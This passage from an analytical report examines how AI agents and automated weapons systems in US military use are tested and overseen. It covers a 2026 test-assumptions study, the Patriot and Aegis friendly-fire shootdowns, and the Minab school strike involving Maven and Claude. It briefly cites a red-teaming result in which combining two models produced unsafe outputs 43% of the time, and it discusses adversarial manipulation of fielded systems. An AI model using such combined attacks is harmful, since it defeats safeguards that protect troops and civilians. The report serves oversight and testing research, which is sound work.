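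Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also warned in a letter to Hegseth that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming allied troops or civilians, hoping that the host country would then restrict American bases or flights. Testing for accidental errors would not reveal that weakness, because an adversary looks for the inputs most likely to cause harm.

### What existing tests can show about AI agents

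In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published a study of whether existing test methods suit AI agents in military command. Such an agent is an AI model with tools and memory that pursues a goal through many steps, sometimes by delegating work to other agents. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what to examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists.

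They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices depend on, and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How AI agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise new sequences of actions, and similar-looking cases can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
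| The connected tools and systems are known before fielding | Agents may gain new tools, or new agents may join, after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small difference early in a task affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | Stored memories change an agent's behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
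| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input |
| An operator can act as a control | Opaque, fast and changing behaviour leaves the operator with less understanding and less time |

One of their scenarios shows why the first assumption matters. An agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, which is routine. It also recommends moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force is committed, which would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as reassignments and might examine only one.

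In another scenario, an agent tracks ships and aircraft across several watches. It passes its own inferences to the next officer along with the sensor reports, and the officer cannot tell them apart. The agent's memory has changed since testing, but its version number has not, so current practice would not require a new test.

Richard and colleagues concluded that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system behaves acceptably. They instead propose ten narrower claims in three groups.

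- **Specifying the system:** The agent has a bounded role and context. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
- **Keeping track of change:** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information in time for the mission.
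- **Combining agents:** Testers confirm for the whole assembly what they showed for its parts. They can observe the messages between agents. They can trace failures to their origin and follow how errors spread. They can detect capabilities or goals that emerge only when agents work together.

The claim about explicit rules looks the most practical. For example, a checker could block any order to fire that lacks a commander's authorisation. It would not need to analyse how the agent produced the order, but it could not verify that the target was the right building.

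Claims about combinations are harder to support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied with less than 3% of direct attacks. They also cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who compared two such designs on a few runs could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

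Some evidence can be gathered only once a team is in service, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that has to be renewed. Evidence would expire when a set condition is met, such as a measured change in behaviour, and a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing a military system. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The study therefore identifies evidence that a programme should produce, but does not show that any fielded system is unsafe.

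### The missing evidence about the operator

None of the ten claims covers the eighth assumption, that an operator can act as a control. Assessing it would take experiments with people. Richard and colleagues add that the assessment also depends on the evidence about stability, because testers can judge whether an officer relies too much on a system only if they know how often it errs. If the agents' error rate keeps drifting, testers can't determine how much reliance would be right.

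That is a sensible boundary for one study, but it leaves out the human operator, on whom American policy depends most. The safety standard can allow less scrutiny of software because an operator makes the decision. Directive 3000.09 relies on human judgment, and the Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

Suppose a programme established all ten claims and showed that its agents' recommendations are wrong 2% of the time. An officer who catches 80% of the errors would let a wrong recommendation through in 0.4% of cases, while one who catches 10% would do so in 1.8%. The programme's results would be the same with either officer, so a commander who knew only those results could not tell which of the two rates to expect.

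A high approval rate would not help the commander either. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when officers stop checking it. They advise recording which recommendations officers reject and why. Testers would still need to know which recommendations were wrong, since an officer who rejects a few at random also produces a record of rejections.

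Richard and colleagues describe fault-tracing tools that could help here. Recording software can capture every input an agent received and every step it took, then replay the run. A tester could alter one step, for instance by giving a unit the wrong fuel level, and measure how many officers notice before they approve the plan. This would extend planted-error tests from single outputs to long chains of decisions. It would also show whether officers catch errors less often in the middle of a chain than in the final recommendation.

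### Proposals for independent certification

Manual 5000.101 currently makes the programme manager responsible for completing the required certifications. Programme managers also answer for cost and schedule, so they have a reason to prefer certification that is easy to obtain. Operational testers are more independent and withhold some test data from the developers, but they report how a system performs and do not certify that a crew and its software are fit for a task.

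Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would also have to disclose known failures and suitable uses in a standard document. The group argues that a system's design largely determines whether meaningful oversight is possible, so checking a system only after it is fielded is too late.

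Before the contract, there is usually no finished screen, trained crew or staffing plan to test. Certifiers could reject software at that stage if it gives an operator no way to inspect its reasoning, but they could not establish how many errors a crew will catch. That would require a second check once the team exists.

The group also proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. This would rule out the most obvious rubber-stamping. But in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, members of the public who had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft did barely better than guessing in practice rounds. Trained officers should do much better, though their performance would depend on the information they have as well as the time.

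Congress has so far focused on human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, making the phrase harder for the Pentagon to abandon, but testers would still have to decide what it means for a particular crew.

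Opponents of independent certification have several good arguments. A certificate for one version of a model may be out of date within weeks, and slow certification could leave troops with an older, worse system. Few outsiders have both the necessary clearances and experience of testing AI. No accepted standard for human-machine teams exists, so a certifier might check only paperwork. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems shares the task of making them safe, and with a certificate in place they could leave that task to the certifier. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* favours adding an AI route to the existing software process over creating a separate one.

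American medical regulation offers a partial answer to the objection about updates. Regulators can approve a plan for specified future changes to a device, so the maker does not need a new approval for each one. Richard and colleagues suggest similar plans for military agents, with renewed approval whenever measured behaviour changes too much. A supplier could then make its software faster without waiting for a new approval, but would need a new test after changing how the software ranks targets.

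A narrower certificate would also address some of the other objections. The Department of Defense's (2025) companion guidebook on autonomous systems lists "task-based certifications" among the uses of test data. An independent body could certify a crew and a software version for one task, such as checking marked buildings in clear weather. Officers would qualify on the software, much as pilots qualify on a type of aircraft, by catching planted errors. They would requalify when an update changed the errors they had to look for. The armed forces would have to release officers for these tests even in wartime, when units are least able to spare them and software is likely to change fastest.

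## What do the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns show?

People were supervising the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis when each shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot, which fires from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed two allied jets during the invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Navy's Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their system. Aegis gave the crew of the Vincennes correct information, but they misreported it.

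### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery detected a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

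Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had few ways to check the classification:

- **Encrypted IFF:** The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not. The likeliest cause was a power failure that gave the airmen no warning.
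- **Unencrypted IFF:** All coalition aircraft used this as well, but the battery had not loaded the codes.
- **The wider air picture:** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The missing reply contributed to the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it, so the crew's check was much weaker than it looked.

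Accounts disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute and concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because a better-trained crew could have used a minute to wait and check, but could have done little in ten seconds.

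It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that the battery was in automatic mode, but the British account, in which the crew decided to fire, fits semi-automatic mode better.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and poor airspace planning.

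### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby because they wanted a second check before firing (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track near Karbala. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home.

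According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Central Command's summary gives a slightly different account, in which a battery and its headquarters mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Tighter classification criteria might have prevented that mistake, but they might not have prevented a false track caused by interference.

The standby rule put a person in the loop by requiring a human order before Patriot could launch, but the person who gave the order did not realise it would cause a launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

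### Known faults and 41,000 flights

Before the war, the Army had evidence of both weaknesses behind the Tornado's loss. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

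Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the Iraq war. Its engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a wrong shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the Iraq war and only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. If the software mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would be false.

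The fratricide rate also depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and this 18% rate is the one a crew needs when it is about to fire. A pilot planning a flight needs the rate per coalition flight, which was only about one in 20,500.

More caution would have put lives at risk. Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so many people could have died if a crew had hesitated over a real missile.

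### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the ship's recorded data, which differ sharply from what the crew believed.

| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
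|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF signal | A type that airliners use, plus one isolated military signal | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Route | Inside a commercial air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Turning off the route to attack |

The isolated military signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed the IFF query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner.

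The crew had seven minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before the decision, but was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. About 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a sailor began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The officer responsible for air defence passed this on to Rogers without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

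Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He believed that Rogers had to treat the aircraft as hostile because it was unidentified, heading for a ship in battle and ignoring the ship's warnings. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every display correctly might still have shot down the airliner.

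### The Army leaned towards the machine, the Navy towards people

In a 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues trace the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns to the organisations that used the systems. The two systems have nearly equivalent modes. Operators of either can identify aircraft manually, let the software identify them and recommend targets, or let it fire unless someone intervenes.

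The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training consisted largely of drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, and its training manual warned that IFF equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's approach encouraged crews to follow the system even when it was wrong. They also argue that the Navy's emphasis on human judgment did not stop a crew under stress from misreading correct information from its system.

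This explanation fits the Tornado well. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the British board is right that the crew had a minute to decide, different training might have saved the jet without any change to the software.

The explanation fits the Vincennes less well. Kahn and colleagues describe the case as a bias against automation and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. But Crowe's review notes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied data that people had to interpret. The air-defence officer didn't look at the console's reading, but this was because he trusted the sailors reporting to him, not because he distrusted the machine. The Navy's reliance on people still contributed, since a false report could pass through several of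 them without anyone checking the data.

### Did the faults begin with procurement?

*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) traces problems with the software back to how the Pentagon bought it. Contractors used a "waterfall" process, in which they fixed the requirements, then designed, built and tested the system in sequence. Operators had little influence until the end, when changes were expensive. Ding argues that this produced confusing displays and left known faults uncorrected.

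For Aegis, his best evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Operators therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, even in combat. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation report does not mention RCA.

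For Patriot, Ding cites misclassifications that testers had found but nobody had corrected. He also argues that experienced crews would have had too little time and information to do much better. This second argument is the weakest part of his case, because the British board concluded that delaying the shot would probably have saved the Tornado. The battery could also have loaded the missing codes without new software.

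The waterfall process also cannot explain accidents by itself, since the same process produced both systems' successes. Ding contrasts these systems with scheduling software that the US Air Force developed in close contact with its users. When the software had an outage during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its engineers fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help. This shows the value of fast feedback, but the software scheduled flights and did not have to identify hostile aircraft.

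Hawley's account supports both explanations. He traces the Patriot shootdowns to design decisions made years earlier, but also to drills, inexperienced crews and a culture of trusting the system.

### Stress or a bad display?

The Navy's investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed from the recordings. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that contradicts the situation they expect. The crew had received warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend, had already labelled the aircraft an F-14, and were in the middle of a battle.

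Crowe excused the crew but still recommended redesigning the Aegis screens to separate crucial information from the rest. He also recommended considering an "ascending" or "descending" label on the large screens. Stress can worsen the effects of poor design, because comparing several numbers over time is hardest for someone under pressure.

Ding describes two other possible reasons for the false report of a descent. The crew may have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude. Or Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. A sailor who entered the old number would then have seen the Navy plane's descent and reported it as the airliner's. The investigators reconstructed operators' actions from the ship's tapes, so a record of which track the sailor had selected could help distinguish this explanation from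 scenario fulfillment.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the known facts fit more than one explanation. For example, if testers find a fault and nobody fixes it or warns the crews, both procurement and training have failed. The explanations differ more clearly on what would prevent the next accident.

| Explanation | What should reduce errors | What would count against it |
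|---|---|---|
| Organisation | New training and firing rules with the same software | Retrained crews fire at just as many false tracks |
| Procurement | Involving operators early in the software's design | Systems designed this way have just as many dangerous faults |
| Stress | A lighter workload with the same display | Crews misread altitude just as often in a calm exercise |
| Display | A direct sign of climb or descent | Crews under pressure misread it just as often |

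After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. They launched no more missiles, so the rest of the Iraq war could not show whether tighter control made Patriot safer.

In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written to correct problems from the war. Fratricides were still far too frequent, and Hawley found that the test crews' training fell short. This suggests that better software is not enough without better training. But the software came from the same kind of procurement process, so the result could also support Ding's argument.

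A later Navy accident could also help test the explanation by Kahn and colleagues. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected (Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The explanation would gain support if Aegis displayed the jet correctly and the crew overruled the system. If Aegis displayed the jet as a missile, the Navy would have made the kind of mistake that Kahn and colleagues associate with the Army.

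A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence. The Army could randomly assign crews to standard or longer training, and separately to the old or a new display, then show them a mix of real and false missile tracks. If longer training cut the share of false tracks that crews fire at from 40% to 20%, about 60 crews would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming five false tracks per crew and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same crew. The same crews could test the display. Procurement is harder to study this way because each programme takes years, so researchers would have to compare many programmes' records of when users reported faults and when engineers fixed them.

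### The assurance case nobody wrote

An assurance case for Patriot in Iraq would have needed at least four claims about friendly aircraft.

| Claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Patriot rarely classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, even if its IFF fails | Operational tests had found misclassifications |
| Crews reject nearly all false missile tracks in the time available | Nobody had tested this |
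| Every battery has current IFF codes and a reliable link to headquarters | The battery that hit the Tornado had neither |
| Patriot launches only when someone intends it to | An order to get ready caused a launch |

The Army could have tested the claim about crews with little effort. As in the remote agents example, if crews had rejected about 283 planted false tracks without a mistake, the result would have supported a rejection rate of at least 95%.

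But even if crews had rejected 95% of false missile tracks, nine such tracks during the war would have meant a 37% chance of firing on at least one. The assurance case would therefore also have had to show that false tracks were rare, and the Army already had test results that cast doubt on this.

For the Vincennes, the Navy would have had to claim that sailors in battle correctly report whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that an officer checks their reports before the captain acts on them. Its tests of Aegis were weak evidence for these claims. Government auditors, whose work Ding cites, had gathered evidence before the shootdown that the tests were too predictable, since crews could work out roughly when an attack would come, from where, and of what type.

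The Navy would also have needed to claim that its firing rules would rarely lead a captain to shoot at an airliner that did not answer warnings. To support that claim, it would have needed data on how many airliners crossed the area and how often they failed to reply. If Crowe was right that the false altitude report probably changed nothing, this claim was the most important one, and better training or a better display might not have made it true.

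## What does the 2026 strike on the Minab school show?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base. The US military had years to identify this building, whereas the Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes had minutes at most to identify a moving aircraft.

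### What is established

Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. In July the Trump administration had still not directly accepted the blame (AP, 2026).

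Sources report different death tolls. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian authorities had earlier told The New York Times that at least 175 people died (Human Rights Watch, 2026). *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) cites Bloomberg's September figure of more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it includes slightly fewer children than Bloomberg's minimum.

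In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It said that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

As far as is known, the Pentagon has not published its own inquiry into the strike, so what the public knows of the findings comes from anonymous officials. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead the inquiry, and the general submitted the findings in April. By July, leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary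 Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the inquiry until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November.

### What Maven and Claude do

American forces find targets and plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images, and analysts are supposed to check them. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

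According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have struck before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, worked inside Maven. Models of this kind let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, and can look for patterns in thousands of detections. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The Wall Street Journal reported a wider role that included "target identification", according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

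The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither CSIS nor Albergotti reports this. The claim may confuse suggesting targets with planning strikes, because software can help plan a strike on a site that people put on a list years earlier. None of these accounts connects Claude to the choice of the Minab school.

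The base next to the school was probably on such a list. Albergotti's military sources call the base a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and say that AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy are therefore of little use here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. These figures are old and measure how well the software recognises objects in images, not whether anyone had kept a record up to date.

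### Five accounts of the cause

News organisations have published at least five accounts of why the strike happened. The New York Times (2026) published the first. Bloomberg's June account is available in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026). The Los Angeles Times article that The Decoder summarises appears to be the same report as Bloomberg's, so it is not independent confirmation. Libnanews (2026) relays CNN's July account.

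| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Main explanation | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | Outdated data and human error; new technology an unlikely cause | US officials |
| 18 March | Semafor (Albergotti) | Analysts missed the school or failed to add it to the database | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| June | Bloomberg (ИноСМИ) | An analyst's note from 2019 never reached the target database | People familiar with the matter |
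| 7 July | CNN (Libnanews) | Commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence was out of date | Three people familiar with the decisions |
| September | Bloomberg (Калинин) | Outdated intelligence and images, and too much reliance on Maven; staff cuts noted | Pentagon officials familiar with the inquiry |

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In March, Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search far more public information than a person can. The school was even included in a list of Iranian businesses. This is a plausible argument about what AI could have done. Bloomberg's September report is about expectations of Maven, which some Central Command staff assumed would detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself.

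Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If Palantir is right about its responsibilities, "reliance on AI" means that staff expected the software to perform a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide. This differs from accepting a wrong recommendation and resembles the school-bus example, where the car and the remote agent could each assume that the other was checking whether it was safe to pass.

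Bloomberg's sources in September were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's in March, when the general had not yet submitted any findings. But officials have a reason to blame the software, and its maker has a reason to blame the data. Without the inquiry's report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave Maven.

### How the old record survived

The June and September accounts agree on most of the path from the analyst's note to the strike:

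1. **The site changed.** Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances between the school and the base, and later a playground and sports markings, as Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, reports.
2. **An analyst noticed.** In 2019 the analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry.
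3. **Later reviews changed nothing.** Analysts examined the site several more times, but nobody corrected the database.
4. **Planners used the database.** Central Command took its coordinates from the old record. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used images that were seven years old.
5. **People approved the strike.** Cooper said that humans approved the targets, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

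Old images are only part of the explanation. Images from seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the analyst spotted the changes, and the wall was built before then. These images were probably recent enough to show that something had changed, but only to a reviewer who compared them with earlier ones. According to Albergotti, a reviewer who did not make that comparison would have had little reason to doubt the record.

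American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Without vetting, human approval could add little protection against this error, because the person approving the target relied on the same record as the software. A second reviewer or a military lawyer with only that record would have had no better chance of catching it.

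Verification usually involves more than reading the record. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start". An online search was clearly feasible, and Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

CNN's account makes the failure look more deliberate. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said commanders were warned that target intelligence was badly out of date but ignored the warnings out of "expediency". If so, the databases had already provided some of the warning that staff expected from Maven. It is unclear whether any warning referred specifically to the school.

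The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm prevention staff by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the site before the strike. NPR (2026) said it could not attribute the strike to the cuts. The record had been wrong for years before the cuts, so a full team might have missed the error too. But its members would have had a reason to ask whether the target was near a school, while analysts maintaining a list of bases may not have.

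### How long could a reviewer spend on each target?

If *r* reviewers are on duty at all times and check *N* targets in 24 hours, the average time for each target is

1,440*r* / *N* minutes.

With 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets, this comes to 28.8 minutes. The number of reviewers is an assumption loosely based on Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

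| Reviewers always on duty (assumed) | Staff needed for eight-hour shifts | Minutes per target | Minutes per reviewer if two check each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 7 |
| 20 | 60 | 29 | 14 |
| 50 | 150 | 72 | 36 |
| 100 | 300 | 144 | 72 |

If the whole cell had only 20 people, working 12-hour shifts, ten would be on duty at a time and each target would get 14 minutes. All these times also assume that reviewers do nothing but check targets. If they spend half of each shift choosing weapons and estimating blast damage, the time for checking each target halves.

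Reviewers would have more time per target if they started earlier. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Over 48 hours, 20 reviewers would have 58 minutes per target, and over two weeks they would have 6.7 hours. But according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners were still adding hundreds of locations to their lists in the weeks before the war. The calculation therefore shows how quickly review time shrinks as the number of targets grows, but not how long anyone spent on the school.

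Even 14 minutes is enough time to search online or check the date of an image, but it is far too little to rebuild an intelligence record. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand old target records for North Korea. Updating 5,000 in exactly a year would have meant completing about 14 a day. Much of the work of keeping schools off a target list therefore has to happen before the war.

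Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, his figures imply that the 2,000 people in the earlier cell did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, still three times the size of the later cell. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour but does not report how many wrong targets either cell accepted.

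### What remains unknown about the AI

The reports indicate that human approval was a weak check because it relied on the same record as the software. They also indicate that some staff expected Maven to detect old intelligence, while its maker denied that it was meant to do this. Both are failures in how the organisation divided the work, and both could have happened without a software malfunction.

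Much less is known about the AI. The public accounts leave open:

- whether Maven proposed the site, ranked it, or only displayed it;
- whether Claude summarised any document about it;
- whether the screen showed the age of the record and the images;
- whether Maven had a function for detecting outdated records, and whether anyone was using it;
- how many other records were out of date, and how many of those people or software caught.

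Without the last of these, nobody can calculate an error rate. One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets does not mean that 99.9% were correct, because other mistakes may be undiscovered or secret.

It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. An older targeting cell could have taken the same coordinates from the same database, but it would have processed fewer targets and might have reached this one later or checked it more carefully. Faster targeting also leads to more errors, even if the error rate stays the same. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, 1,300 strikes will include about one such error and 13,000 about 13.

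### Changes since the strike

In an unpublished April revision of its targeting doctrine, seen by Bloomberg, the Pentagon called for standardised target intelligence throughout the military and told staff not to rely on local databases. This addresses the break between the analyst's tool and the target database, though it is unclear whether the Minab strike prompted the revision. The Pentagon also plans to replace MIDB with MARS, a more automated system, but the change is years late. The US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing problems with MIDB in 2020.

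These changes apply to the whole military and do not show what Central Command's reviewers now do differently. A rule requiring vetting of any record older than a certain age would be stronger evidence of improvement, provided the command also published how often its officers waived the rule.

Some targeting experts want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person for review. This would add information from outside the military's own records, but it would also produce false alarms. Testers would therefore have to measure how many conflicts reviewers dismiss and how many of the dismissed conflicts were real. Public maps can be wrong or incomplete, so a site with no conflict would still need checking.

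### Earlier use in Syria and Somalia

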